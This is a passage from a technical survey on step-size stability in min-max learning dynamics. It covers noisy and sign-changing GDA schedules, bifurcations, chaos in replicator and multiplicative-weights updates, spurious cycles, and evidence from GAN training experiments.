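| Strongly monotone | The players reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite mean time, and spend most of their time near it. | The same, with a neighbourhood whose radius is proportional to √η. |

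The players do come back, even though the return takes infinite time on average. On f = xy, their distance from the origin behaves like that of a particle diffusing in the plane, which returns to any disc around the origin with probability 1. Very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite.

The speed of divergence also differs greatly between the two null-monotone results. If the players start at the origin of f = xy, the mean squared distance in the continuous model grows in proportion to time, and reaches 10s² in the time taken by 1,000 updates at η = 0.1. Under GDA it is s²((1 + η²)ᵏ − 1) after k updates, or about 21,000s² after the same 1,000. In the discrete game, once noise moves the players off the equilibrium, the finite step drives them outwards. Lotidis and colleagues add that the mean distance also diverges for shrinking steps if their squares have an infinite sum,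 the same threshold as without noise.

Their discrete theorem for strongly monotone games has no upper limit on the step size, so it cannot hold for unconstrained games. The running example with a = 0.1 and b = 1 is strongly monotone, but at η = 0.25 the players diverge with or without noise. The radius in the theorem appears to assume bounded gradients, which a strongly monotone game can have only if the players choose from a bounded set.

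### What no decreasing schedule can do

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of games, no step-size schedule makes noisy GDA fast if the timescale ratio τ is fixed and the steps never increase.

In these games the first player may face any smooth landscape, but the second player's problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality, ½‖∇ᵧf‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)), where φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). The second player's gradient can then be small only when y is nearly a best response. Let ℓ bound how fast the gradients change, let κ = ℓ/μ, and let Δ bound how far φ starts above its minimum. To bring the gradient of φ down to size ε, the best schedule needs a number of updates of order

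κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔs²/ε⁴,

where s² now bounds the noise variance of each player's gradient. The order is exact, because earlier upper bounds match it. A modified method, Smoothed-AGDA, replaces κ² by κ and κ⁴ by κ², apart from logarithms. A constant step, chosen in advance from the number of updates, already achieves the best order for GDA, so lowering the step during the run gains at most a constant factor.

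Part of the proof concerns schedules that begin with steps that are too large. Ha uses the game

f = ((ℓ + μ)/4)(xy − y²), for which φ(x) = ((ℓ + μ)/16)x².

The first player's position x should go to zero, and the second player's best response is y = x/2. If x stays fixed, an ascent step of size η multiplies the second player's distance from that response by 1 − η(ℓ + μ)/2. This factor is below −1 once η exceeds 4/(ℓ + μ), and below −3 at the threshold of 8/ℓ that Ha uses. Below −1, the second player overshoots by more with each step, and its position appears in the first player's gradient.

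For example, let ℓ = 1 and μ = 0.01, with a step of 0.08 for the first player and 8 for the second. The players start at x = 1 and y = 0.5, an exact best response. For ten updates x stays between 0.4 and 1.1. It then reaches 2.1 after eleven updates and about 106 after fifteen, even though the first player's step is small. If at least about half of the steps in a run are this large, the bound follows from the game alone.

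For other schedules, Ha combines a long, even slope that the first player must descend, which takes a large total of steps, with noise in the second player's gradient, which pushes the first player off course by an amount that grows with the same total. A schedule that reduces one difficulty therefore worsens the other. This argument applies when τ is at least of order κ². For smaller τ, there is a game in which the players orbit forever without approaching the solution, even with exact gradients.

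The bound does not cover schedules that rise again or change sign, and Ha leaves open whether those could do better.

### Steps that change sign

Shugart and Altschuler show that GDA converges on f = xy only if the steps vary over time, differ between the players, and are sometimes negative. If x moves with step αₖ and y with step βₖ, the update multiplies areas by 1 + αₖβₖ. This factor is at least 1 when both steps are nonnegative, which rules out every shrinking schedule and alternating GDA, where one of the two steps is always zero. When the steps are equal, the factor is 1 + αₖ², so changing their common sign doesn't help. Constant steps fail whatever their signs, because the multipliers are 1 ± √(−αβ) and at least one has absolute value 1 or more. The same holds for every bilinear game with B ≠ 0.

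Their "slingshot" schedule for bilinear games has all three properties. In the first update x uses step h and y uses −h, and in the second the signs swap. The second player thus starts by moving the wrong way, and the first player does so next. The product of the two update matrices, with the second update on the left, is

```
[  I    hB ] [   I   −hB ]     [ I − h²BBᵀ       0      ]
[ hBᵀ    I ] [ −hBᵀ    I ]  =  [     0       I − h²BᵀB  ]
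```

The top-right block is −hB + hB = 0, and the top-left block is I + hB·(−hBᵀ) = I − h²BBᵀ. If B is square and invertible, the players converge for every h below √2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of B. On f = xy, each pair of updates multiplies x and y by 1 − h², so with h = 1 the players reach the origin exactly after two updates.

On f = xy with h = 0.5, alternating the two updates converges even though either one would diverge if repeated. Each update has multipliers 1 + h and 1 − h, so its spectral radius is 1.5. The first update stretches displacements along (1, −1) and shrinks them along (1, 1), while the second does the reverse. Each pair of updates therefore multiplies every displacement by (1 + h)(1 − h) = 0.75. The spectral radius of a single update isn't enough to determine whether the players converge, because it measures how much the update stretches displacements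 but not in which direction.

The gradient flow also fails to predict the effect of this schedule. Each player's two steps add up to zero, so no flow time passes and the players should stay where they are. But they do move, and Shugart and Altschuler compare the schedule to parallel parking, where driving forwards and backwards at slightly different angles moves the car sideways. The net movement, of order h², is a gradient descent step on ½‖∇f‖², which is zero at an equilibrium.

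That movement is also fast. When the largest singular value is ten times the smallest, extragradient needs about 940 gradient evaluations to get ten times closer to the equilibrium, and optimistic GDA needs about 1,380. The slingshot schedule needs about 230 with the best constant h, and 30 if h varies from pair to pair according to a classical formula based on Chebyshev polynomials. Shugart and Altschuler prove that no method using only gradients has a better worst-case guarantee on bilinear games, but using the formula requires knowing the range of singular values and the number of updates in advance.

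The speed depends on the game being nearly linear, and it is useful only if the fixed point is a solution of the game. For any quadratic payoff with Hessian H, two slingshot updates multiply the displacement from the fixed point by I − h²H². When H is invertible and h is small, this brings the players closer to the fixed point, even if that point is a maximum for the player who wants a minimum. On payoffs with nonlinear gradients, the schedule can fail to converge. Shugart and Altschuler therefore use a second version, in which one player, chosen at random, skips the second update of the pair. On average, this keeps half of an ordinary GDA step of size h as well as the sideways movement. They prove that this version converges on smooth convex-concave games, at rates of the same order as extragradient's.

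These results assume exact gradients, and noise weakens the slingshot more than it weakens GDA near a strongly attracting equilibrium. The useful movement is of order h², but each update still lets in noise of size h, which does not cancel over the pair. On f = xy with total noise variance s² per update, the first version settles at a mean squared distance of

s²(2 + h²)/(2 − h²).

This tends to s² as h goes to zero, so smaller steps cannot bring the players closer than about s. Extragradient with a constant step has the same floor on this game because its pull is also of order η². Hsieh and colleagues note that look-ahead methods need additional techniques, such as variance reduction or variable step-size schedules, to converge when gradients are noisy.

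## What happens once the step passes the stability limit?

When a game's payoff is quadratic, the updates are linear, and above the limit the players diverge to infinity from almost every starting point. With nonlinear gradients, the players still move away from the equilibrium, but the terms that the linear test drops can stop them from diverging. They may then alternate between two points, circle on a closed curve, or move without ever repeating. A change like this in long-run behaviour as a parameter passes a threshold is called a bifurcation, and its type depends on where the multiplier leaves the unit circle.

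### Three exits from the unit circle

Under simultaneous GDA, the stability limit for an eigenvalue λ of the game Jacobian M is η = 2 Re λ/|λ|². At this step size, the multiplier 1 − ηλ equals −λ/λ̄, where λ̄ is the complex conjugate of λ. The multiplier therefore crosses the unit circle at an angle that depends only on the ratio of λ's imaginary part (rotation) to its real part (pull). If M has several eigenvalues, the multiplier for the one with the smallest limit crosses first.

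| Eigenvalues of M | Limit on η | Turn per update at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 180° |
| 1 ± i | 1 | 90° |
| 1 ± 2i | 0.4 | 53° |
| 0.1 ± i | 0.198 | 11° |

When a real eigenvalue crosses −1, each update moves the players to the opposite side of the equilibrium. This is a period-doubling bifurcation, the only kind that plain gradient descent on a single loss can undergo as the step grows. For example, with step size η, the loss x²/2 − x⁴/4 gives the update x − η(x − x³), which has a stability limit of η = 2. Above that limit, the update has a two-step cycle between the points ±√(1 − 2/η), and nearby starting points converge to it when η is between 2 and 3. At η = 2.2, the cycle alternates between about 0.30 and −0.30.

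If the sign of the fourth-power term is changed, so that the loss is x²/2 + x⁴/4, the player diverges from every start except 0 once η exceeds 2. Even at η = 1.9, the player diverges from any start more than 0.23 from 0, and this distance shrinks to zero as η approaches 2. The eigenvalue at the origin is 1 for both losses, so the linear test gives the same result for both.

When a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the unit circle, the players begin to circle (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation). The second running example with a = 0.1 and b = 1 has a step limit of 0.198. Adding x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 to it raises the curvature a by about 3r²/4 at distance r from the origin, averaged over a turn. At η = 0.25, the players spiral out until this extra curvature has raised the step limit to 0.25, at r ≈ 0.19, and then stay close to a circle of that radius. If the signs of the fourth-power terms are reversed,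 the players keep spiraling outward.

The last way a multiplier can leave the unit circle is through +1. For simultaneous GDA this requires λ = 0, which only a change in the game can produce, and the continuous-time flow then reaches its stability limit too. For extragradient, a change in step size is enough, because the multiplier 1 − ηλ + η²λ² returns to 1 at ηλ = 1. On the loss x²/2 − x⁴/4, two new fixed points of the update appear at ±√(1 − 1/η) once η exceeds 1. The gradient at these points isn't zero, but the trial step from either one lands exactly on the origin, where the gradient is zero, so the player doesn't move. These false fixed points are attracting for η between 1 and about 1.62. At η = 1.2 the player comes to rest at 0.41 or −0.41, where the gradient has size 0.34.

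For some methods, the eigenvalues of M are not enough to predict where an eigenvalue of the update leaves the unit circle. In the second running example, M has complex eigenvalues, but alternating GDA loses stability when an eigenvalue of its update crosses the circle at −1.

### One flow and three updates

*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three update rules with the same continuous limit. It uses a congestion game, in which a choice yields less the more popular it is. Members of a large population each choose A or B and meet at random. Two people with the same choice get nothing. If their choices differ, the one who chose A gets p and the other gets 1 − p. (The paper allows any two positive gains, but rescaling the step makes them sum to 1.)

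Let x be the share choosing A. Then A earns p(1 − x) on average, B earns (1 − p)x, and the population as a whole earns x(1 − x). The two choices pay the same at x = p, which is the equilibrium. The replicator equation, the standard flow of evolutionary game theory, lets a choice's share grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(p − x).

This flow converges to p from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The three discrete models below use step δ in place of η.

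- In the biological model, payoffs are offspring. Over one generation, the number of A types grows by the factor 1 + δp(1 − x) and the whole population by 1 + δx(1 − x), so the new share is x(1 + δp(1 − x))/(1 + δx(1 − x)).
- In the imitation model, people now and then look at a random other person and copy a better-paid choice, with probability proportional to the difference in pay. The new share is x + δx(1 − x)(p − x), which is Euler's method applied to the replicator equation.
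- In exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, each choice has a weight that grows by the factor e^(δ·payoff), and the shares are proportional to the weights. The odds x/(1 − x) therefore grow by the factor e^(δ(p − x)).

Subtracting p from the first two formulas shows that the biological model multiplies the distance to equilibrium, x − p, by 1/(1 + δx(1 − x)) at each step, and imitation multiplies it by 1 − δx(1 − x). At x = p, these factors are the slopes of the two updates. Exponential weights is easiest to analyze using the log odds, ℓ, which changes by δ(p − x) at each step. Near equilibrium, x changes by p(1 − p) per unit of ℓ, so the slope of the update at x = p is 1 − δp(1 − p).

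| Model | Slope at p | Stable for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1/(1 + δp(1 − p)) | every δ |
| Imitation | 1 − δp(1 − p) | δ < 2/(p(1 − p)) |
| Exponential weights | 1 − δp(1 − p) | δ < 2/(p(1 − p)) |

The biological factor lies between 0 and 1 at every x, not just near p. The share therefore moves towards p without overshooting it, and converges from every interior start for every step size. Dividing by the growth of the whole population limits how far a large δ can move the share. The slope has the same form as the proximal point multiplier, 1/(1 + ηλ), with λ = p(1 − p), although this model doesn't require solving an implicit equation.

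In the other two models, a large step overshoots. Both slopes pass −1 at δ = 2/(p(1 − p)), which is the usual limit 2/λ for a real eigenvalue. Up to that value, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove convergence to p from every interior starting point, so the local test also holds globally here.

### From two-step cycles to chaos

The two unstable models also behave differently past the threshold. In the imitation model, the step can be no larger than the smaller of 4/(1 − p)² and 4/p², because larger steps can give shares below 0 or above 1. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, this maximum is below the stability limit, so imitation always converges. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, steps above the stability limit make the equilibrium repelling, and all but countably many starting points fail to converge to it. For p between about 0.444 and 0.556, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also prove that large enough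 permitted steps produce orbits of every period and Li–Yorke chaos.

Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two points come arbitrarily close together but also keep separating to some distance that doesn't shrink to zero. A typical starting point may not behave this way, because the set can have zero length and almost all other starting points may settle into an ordinary cycle.

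In exponential weights, δ can be arbitrarily large, and for every p other than 1/2 the dynamics become chaotic once δ is large enough. Three updates change the log-odds by δ(3p − x₀ − x₁ − x₂). Suppose p is below 1/2, and choose a positive start x₀ between 3p − 1 and p. If δ is large enough, x₁ is so close to 1 that x₀ + x₁ + x₂ exceeds 3p, which gives x₃ < x₀ < x₁. By a known theorem, a continuous map of an interval with this ordering has an orbit of period three. Li and Yorke's theorem, "period three implies chaos", then shows that the map is chaotic. The case of p above 1/2 follows by swapping the names of A and B.

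At p = 1/2 exactly, exponential weights never produces behavior more complex than a cycle of period two, but imitation does. With u = 2x − 1, the imitation update becomes u − (δ/4)(u − u³), which is gradient descent on the earlier loss u²/2 − u⁴/4 with η = δ/4. At the largest permitted step, δ = 16, the update is 4u³ − 3u. If u = cos θ, this equals cos 3θ, so every update triples a small error in θ.

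For p = 0.45, the paper's diagrams show how differently the two models approach chaos.

| Event at p = 0.45 | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium loses stability | δ = 8.08 | δ = 8.08 |
| Cycle of two gives way to cycle of four | about 10.5 | about 25 |
| Period three appears | about 12.5 | about 55.5 |
| Largest permitted step | 13.2 | none |

The caption to those diagrams gives the first threshold as 22/9, or about 2.4. That is a misprint, since the formula beside it, 2/(0.45 · 0.55), equals 8.08.

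### Large steps and large crowds

The chaos result for exponential weights began with a game of two players and two routes. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) start both players with the same probabilities, so a single number describes them both. Their first example is the map above with p = 1/2 and δ = 10, where almost every shared starting probability leads to a cycle between about 0.145 and 0.855. Both players crowd onto one route, find it congested, and move together to the other. Their second example corresponds to p = 3/4 and δ = 24 and has an orbit of period three.

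With two players, the cycle lasts only if they start with identical log-odds. If their log-odds differ at all, each exponential-weights update changes the difference by δ times the difference in their probabilities, which has the same sign. The gap therefore grows at every update until the players are on different routes, which is an equilibrium. The cycle survives in a population because there is only one share x, so there is no gap to grow.

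Palaiopanos and colleagues also study a linear variant, which multiplies the probability of each choice by 1 − ε·cost before rescaling, where ε is the step. It converges in every congestion game, for any number of players, as long as these factors remain positive. They prove this by showing that the expected value of the game's potential function falls at every update unless the system is already at a fixed point. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos note that their biological model is the same linear rule written differently. The linear and exponential variants agree to first order in the step, and textbooks seldom distinguish them.

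In the two-player example, a step of 10 means that one unit of cost multiplies a weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Nobody would choose such a step in practice, but *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows a more ordinary way to reach such values. When travel costs grow with the number of drivers N, the map depends only on N·ln(1/(1 − ε)), so doubling N has the same effect as doubling ln(1/(1 − ε)), which measures the step. Any fixed ε, however small, is therefore too large when there are enough drivers. Lowering the step over time doesn't help if the population grows fast enough to compensate.

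### Zero-sum games have no stable step

In the congestion game, learning becomes unstable only when the step size exceeds a threshold, but in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability, exponential weights is unstable at any step size.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Near the equilibrium, where both play heads half the time, one update with step δ changes the players' log-odds from (u, v) to (u + δv, v − δu). This is the same as simultaneous GDA on f = xy, except that it rotates in the opposite direction, so the players spiral outwards at every step size, while the continuous-time flow stays on a closed orbit.

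Farther from the equilibrium x\*, where the linear argument no longer applies, we can track a quantity H that the replicator flow keeps fixed. H is minus the sum of x\*ⱼ ln xⱼ over all moves of all players. Apart from a constant, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the current probabilities are from x\*. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that exponential weights never lowers H, and that play still moves away from equilibrium when players use different or even decreasing steps. Independently, Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, quantified the increase for steps up to 1/4. If all players use the same step, each update raises H, up to constant factors, by the square of the step times the variance of the payoffs across a player's moves,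 summed over players. That sum is zero only when each player's moves all have the same payoff, which for fully mixed play happens only at an equilibrium. H therefore grows without bound, so at any late enough time some move has a probability close to zero.

The move whose probability is close to zero keeps changing. For two-player games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, Cheung proves that at small step sizes, at least two probabilities fall below any given level and recover above a fixed one infinitely often. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same drift to the boundary, where some probabilities are zero, when players see only sampled moves, so this randomness does not stabilize the equilibrium.

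In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) say that this behavior is chaotic in the sense of Lyapunov. They track the total payoff each move would have earned so far, and show that one update expands volumes in the space of these totals by a factor of about 1 + Cδ², where C is positive in every nontrivial zero-sum game. For matching pennies, C is 16x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x and y are the two players' probabilities of heads. The distance between two nearby starting points therefore doubles within a time of order 1/δ².

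This is a much weaker property than Li–Yorke chaos. Simultaneous GDA on f = xy has it too, although its iterates only spiral outwards. The exponential rate also holds only while all probabilities stay above some fixed level, since C goes to zero at the boundary. Cheung and Piliouras use this limitation to show that every open set contains a starting point from which play comes close to the boundary. A running total, scaled by the step, can change by at most δ in one round, so in the long run volumes can grow only like a power of time, and exponential growth can't continue. The same argument works for steps that shrink like a large enough constant divided by √t. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the volume method to show that in almost all zero-sum games play doesn't remain near equilibrium, although rock-paper-scissors fails one of its assumptions.

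### Cycles that the flow already has

A player who sees cycling may be tempted to lower the step. That works only if the step caused the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues give a game where it didn't:

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε small and positive.

The only fixed point is the origin, where the second player's payoff is at a minimum in y. Along the flow, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate over a circle around the origin is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. The flow therefore has an attracting cycle at a radius of about 1.15, with no fixed point on it. Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor. They prove that with small, suitably shrinking steps, GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and the proximal point method converge to it with high probability when they start nearby.

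Their theorems don't cover constant steps, so they rely on simulations for that case. Averaging over one turn of the cycle gives an estimate of its radius r. At each iteration, the finite step size adds η²r² to the squared distance r² under GDA and subtracts about as much under extragradient. The cycle therefore moves to r² ≈ (4/3)(1 + η/ε) for GDA and r² ≈ (4/3)(1 − η/ε) for extragradient. The table uses ε = 0.01.

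| Step η | Radius under GDA | Radius under extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 0.005 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | no cycle, converges to the origin |

Rerunning with smaller steps therefore distinguishes the two kinds of cycle. As η goes to zero, a cycle that belongs to the flow settles at a fixed size. A cycle created by the step either shrinks to nothing, like the ring of radius √(2η/3) in the game f = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, or disappears once η is below the limit. In the last row of the table, extragradient with η above ε escapes the cycle only by converging to a point that the second player would want to leave, so this result is not a success. Look-ahead methods showed the same false attraction at eigenvalues such as −0.1 ± i.

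A second example, f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y) with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6, has a good solution near (0.08, 0.4) that attracts the flow. But a repelling cycle surrounds the solution, and an attracting cycle surrounds the repelling one. Players who start outside the repelling cycle never reach the solution, and noisy gradients can push out those who start inside. Hsieh and colleagues also tried several methods that use second derivatives and adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step from past gradients. These also failed on the two games.

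### What averages still guarantee

For exponential weights in the two-route game, the average share is exactly right even in the chaotic regime. Adding up the changes in log-odds over T updates gives

ℓ_T − ℓ₀ = δ·(p − x₀ + p − x₁ + … + p − x_{T−1}).

The iterates end up in an interval that excludes 0 and 1, so the left side is bounded and the average of x approaches p at the rate 1/T. Chotibut and colleagues state that the average converges to p for every step size and every interior starting point.

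This depends on the update being additive in the log-odds, and the imitation update is not. With p = 0.45 and δ = 10, imitation settles into a cycle between about 0.223 and 0.616, with an average of 0.42.

Even when the average matches the equilibrium, the total travel cost can be well above the optimum. Total cost rises with the square of the number of drivers on a route, so swings around the equilibrium increase it on average. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average total cost, relative to the best possible, is 1 + V/(p(1 − p)), where V is the mean squared distance of x from p. In the cycle between 0.145 and 0.855, half the population takes each route on average, but the total cost is 50% above the optimum. It approaches twice the optimum as the step grows. Average regret is also proportional to V, so it doesn't vanish, and a driver would have done better by staying on one route throughout.

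In zero-sum games the argument runs in the opposite order, because the guarantee comes from regret. If neither player's average regret exceeds r, then neither can gain more than 2r by deviating from the pair of average strategies. For exponential weights with a fixed step δ, Cheung quotes the standard bound on average regret after T rounds, which is 2δ plus a term that falls like 1/(δT). When T is large, the average strategies are therefore within order δ of an equilibrium, even if actual play swings between extremes. Gradient descent with a fixed step can do better in games with two moves per player. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that its average regret goes to zero in these games, using the fact that play moves away from equilibrium.

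Both zero-sum guarantees need payoffs that are linear in each player's probabilities, or at least convex-concave. Without that, an average can be meaningless. In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, the running average of a cycling path settles at points where the gradients aren't zero, even though a plot of the averages would look like convergence.

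## Do the step-size results hold when the players are neural networks?

The step limits derived so far assume a known equilibrium, a fixed Jacobian and, in most cases, exact gradients. Neural network training rarely meets any of these conditions. Most of the experimental evidence comes from GANs trained between 2017 and 2021, whose networks are small by current standards.

### Rotation in trained GANs

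In 2017 Mescheder and colleagues trained a small GAN on points in the plane, drawn from eight narrow clusters around a circle. Each player had four hidden layers of 16 units and was trained with RMSProp, which divides the gradient by a running measure of its size. The generator's output was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps of simultaneous updates, but it settled on all eight with consensus optimisation, which adds (γ/2)‖F‖² to both players' losses. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of the game Jacobian M lay very close to the imaginary axis, where simultaneous GDA converges only with tiny steps.

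The penalty replaces M by M + γMᵀM at a fixed point. On f = xy the eigenvalues become γ ± i, so GDA converges for η below 2γ/(1 + γ²). This limit is 1 for γ = 1 but only about 0.2 for γ = 10. The penalty can also stabilise bad fixed points. In the second running example, whose eigenvalues are −0.1 ± i, it raises the real part to −0.1 + 1.01γ, which is positive once γ exceeds about 0.1. Look-ahead methods can also be attracted to bad points, but not when the steps are small. Reducing η doesn't help here, because the penalised flow itself converges to the bad point. The 2018 paper by Mescheder and colleagues lists this kind of attraction as a drawback of the penalty.

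*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Berard, Gidel and colleagues, tested for rotation in larger GANs with two kinds of loss. In the non-saturating loss, the generator minimises −log D, where D is the discriminator's score for a fake sample, so the game is no longer zero-sum. WGAN-GP uses a different measure of the distance between real and fake data, and penalises steep discriminators. They trained the GANs on a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

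The Gaussian mixture experiment used exact gradients. The gradient norm kept fluctuating under gradient descent but became small under extragradient. The image experiments combined extragradient with Adam, and the largest eigenvalues of M at the best parameters found often had large imaginary parts. With the non-saturating loss, the complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, while with WGAN-GP they spread further to the right, which is safer for stability.

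These end points were not local Nash equilibria. The generator's own Hessian always had a significant negative eigenvalue, so the generator could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed put. Berard and colleagues explain this with a small game in which the generator controls two numbers and the discriminator one. At its fixed point,

```
M = [ −1   0   −1 ]
    [  0   2   −2 ]
    [  5   4    0 ]
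```

The −1 in the corner means that the generator's loss curves downwards in its first parameter. The eigenvalues are 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, so the flow still converges, because the discriminator responds before the generator moves far in that direction. Simultaneous GDA converges there only for η below 0.075.

A single negative eigenvalue of a player's Hessian rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Proving stability is harder, because computing only a few of the largest eigenvalues misses the slow directions. Berard and colleagues found that some end points had eigenvalues of M with negative real parts but performed about as well as the stable ones. Good images are therefore weak evidence that training has reached a stable equilibrium.

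### Solving the flow more accurately

If the finite step causes the instability, following the flow more closely should remove it. Qin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) by replacing Euler's method with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine gradients from several trial points into one step. Each step of Heun's method (RK2) uses two gradients and has an error of order η³. Each step of the fourth-order method (RK4) uses four gradients and has an error of order η⁵.

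The paper's toy example uses a matrix M with rows (0.1, −1) and (1, 0). Simultaneous GDA converges only if the step size is below the trace of M divided by its determinant, which is 0.1 here. After 200 steps of size 0.2, GDA has multiplied the distance from the equilibrium by about 7.2, while Heun's method has shrunk it to about 0.135 of its starting value, the same as the continuous-time flow.

Along an eigenvector, the multipliers for RK2 and RK4 are the power series for e^(−ηλ), cut off after the second and fourth powers. With eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, the step-size limit is about 1.04 for RK2 and 2.94 for RK4, compared with 0.198 for GDA. Both limits are still larger than GDA's after dividing by the number of gradients per step. But on f = xy, the flow itself circles the equilibrium without approaching it, so following the flow more accurately doesn't guarantee convergence. Each step of Heun's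 method, a form of RK2, still multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η⁴/4. RK4 has a slight inward error there, so it converges for η below 2.83, though extremely slowly at small steps.

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used the non-saturating loss and plain gradient steps without Adam. Training with Euler's method became unstable at step sizes of 0.04 and above, while RK2 and RK4 still worked. Switching from Euler (first order) to RK2 (second order) improved training considerably, but RK4 (fourth order) added little more. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The baseline, SN-GAN, limits how steep each layer of the discriminator can be.

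| Method | Smaller network, best FID | After 1 million updates | ResNet, best FID | After 1 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK4 with penalty | 17.66 | 18.05 | 11.85 | 12.50 |
| RK4 with penalty and Adam's rescaling | 17.47 | 23.20 | 12.11 | 20.32 |
| SN-GAN | 21.71 | 26.16 | 15.97 | 23.98 |

Without Adam's rescaling, RK4 stayed close to its best score until the end of training, but with the rescaling it deteriorated. An accurate solver is therefore not enough to prevent this when the optimiser changes the vector field that the solver follows.

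The penalty in the table complicates the comparison. Qin and colleagues added κ‖∇G‖² (they write λ for κ) to the discriminator's loss, where ∇G is the generator's gradient, because that gradient could otherwise explode. They describe the penalty as a way to control integration error, but it also changes the flow. In a bilinear game f = σxy, it gives the second player curvature 2κσ², and GDA then converges for η below 2κ as long as σ is less than 1/κ. For larger σ the limit is lower. At their step of 0.02, convergence would require κ above 0.01. In their experiments, Euler's method was clearly worse than RK2 at κ = 0.002, and the gap narrowed at κ = 0.01. A GAN is not bilinear, so the similarity between this threshold and the experimental results may be a coincidence, but part of the improvement could come from added curvature instead of better integration.

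The solver comparison at equal κ is the cleaner evidence that discretisation error matters. The comparison with SN-GAN changes several things at once.

### Cancelling the drift

Rosca and colleagues tested the same hypothesis in 2021 without changing the solver. In their modified flow, interaction terms push each player towards places where the opponent's gradient is large. If those terms cause the instability, penalties that cancel them should improve training.

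They trained zero-sum GANs on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent, without momentum. They tried four learning rates between 0.001 and 0.05 for each player, with five random seeds, and plotted the best 10% of runs. Simultaneous updates did much worse than alternating ones, and RK4 did better than either when the learning rates were equal. Cancelling the interaction terms brought simultaneous updates up to the level of RK4. It also matched the best Inception Score that Adam reached, about 7.5, though it needed more iterations. (The Inception Score rewards varied images that a classifier can recognise with confidence.)

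The theory predicted both the form and the size of the penalties, so there was no need to search for coefficients. Consensus optimisation also penalises each player's own gradient, and with coefficients of the same size, it did worse than cancelling the interaction terms alone.

The modified flow also predicted which ratios of discriminator to generator learning rate would work well with alternating updates. When the discriminator moves first, its learning rate must exceed half the generator's for the drift to push both players towards small discriminator gradients. Rosca and colleagues tried ratios from 0.1 to 5, and those above 0.5 did best. With simultaneous updates, ratios above 0.5 had no such advantage, as predicted.

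However, cancelling the terms did not help at every learning rate, and results varied more between seeds. With the non-saturating loss, switching from simultaneous to alternating updates made little difference. Alternation can also hurt when the players share a loss. Rosca and colleagues split a digit classifier into an early half and a late half, and found that updating the halves in turn gave larger gradients and less stable training than updating both at once.

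### Momentum and update order under Adam

Feng and colleagues ran a more recent GAN experiment in their 2025 analysis of momentum. They trained WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 for each player, a batch size of 64, and Adam at a learning rate of 0.0002 that fell linearly during training. Both players updated once per iteration. Only the momentum parameter and the order of updates varied between runs.

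Their modified flow predicts that when interaction dominates, smaller momentum and alternating updates lead training through regions with smaller gradients. They therefore recorded FID and the running average of ‖F‖² over training. Smaller momentum and alternating updates each gave smaller average gradients and better FID.

This supports the predicted ordering, using an optimiser that practitioners use. It doesn't test their formula for the largest stable step, which would require raising the learning rate until each setting fails. They also didn't check that interaction dominates curvature in the GAN, as the theory assumes. Average gradient size doesn't measure stability, since ‖F‖ can be small near a repelling equilibrium. The link between small gradients and good images is a correlation across a few settings, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out stochastic gradients.

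### What the local test leaves out

Mini-batch noise does more than add random errors to the gradient. Each batch has its own loss and therefore its own Jacobian. Suppose that in the second running example the curvature a is the same for every batch, but the interaction varies independently from batch to batch with mean b and variance v. The expected squared distance from the equilibrium then shrinks only if

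η < 2a/(a² + b² + v).

With a = 0.1, b = 1 and v = 1, the step-size limit drops from 0.198 to about 0.100, although the average Jacobian is unchanged. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) similarly explains that the full-batch Hessian can be misleading in ordinary training. It uses Batch Sharpness, a measure based on curvature along the direction of the stochastic update.

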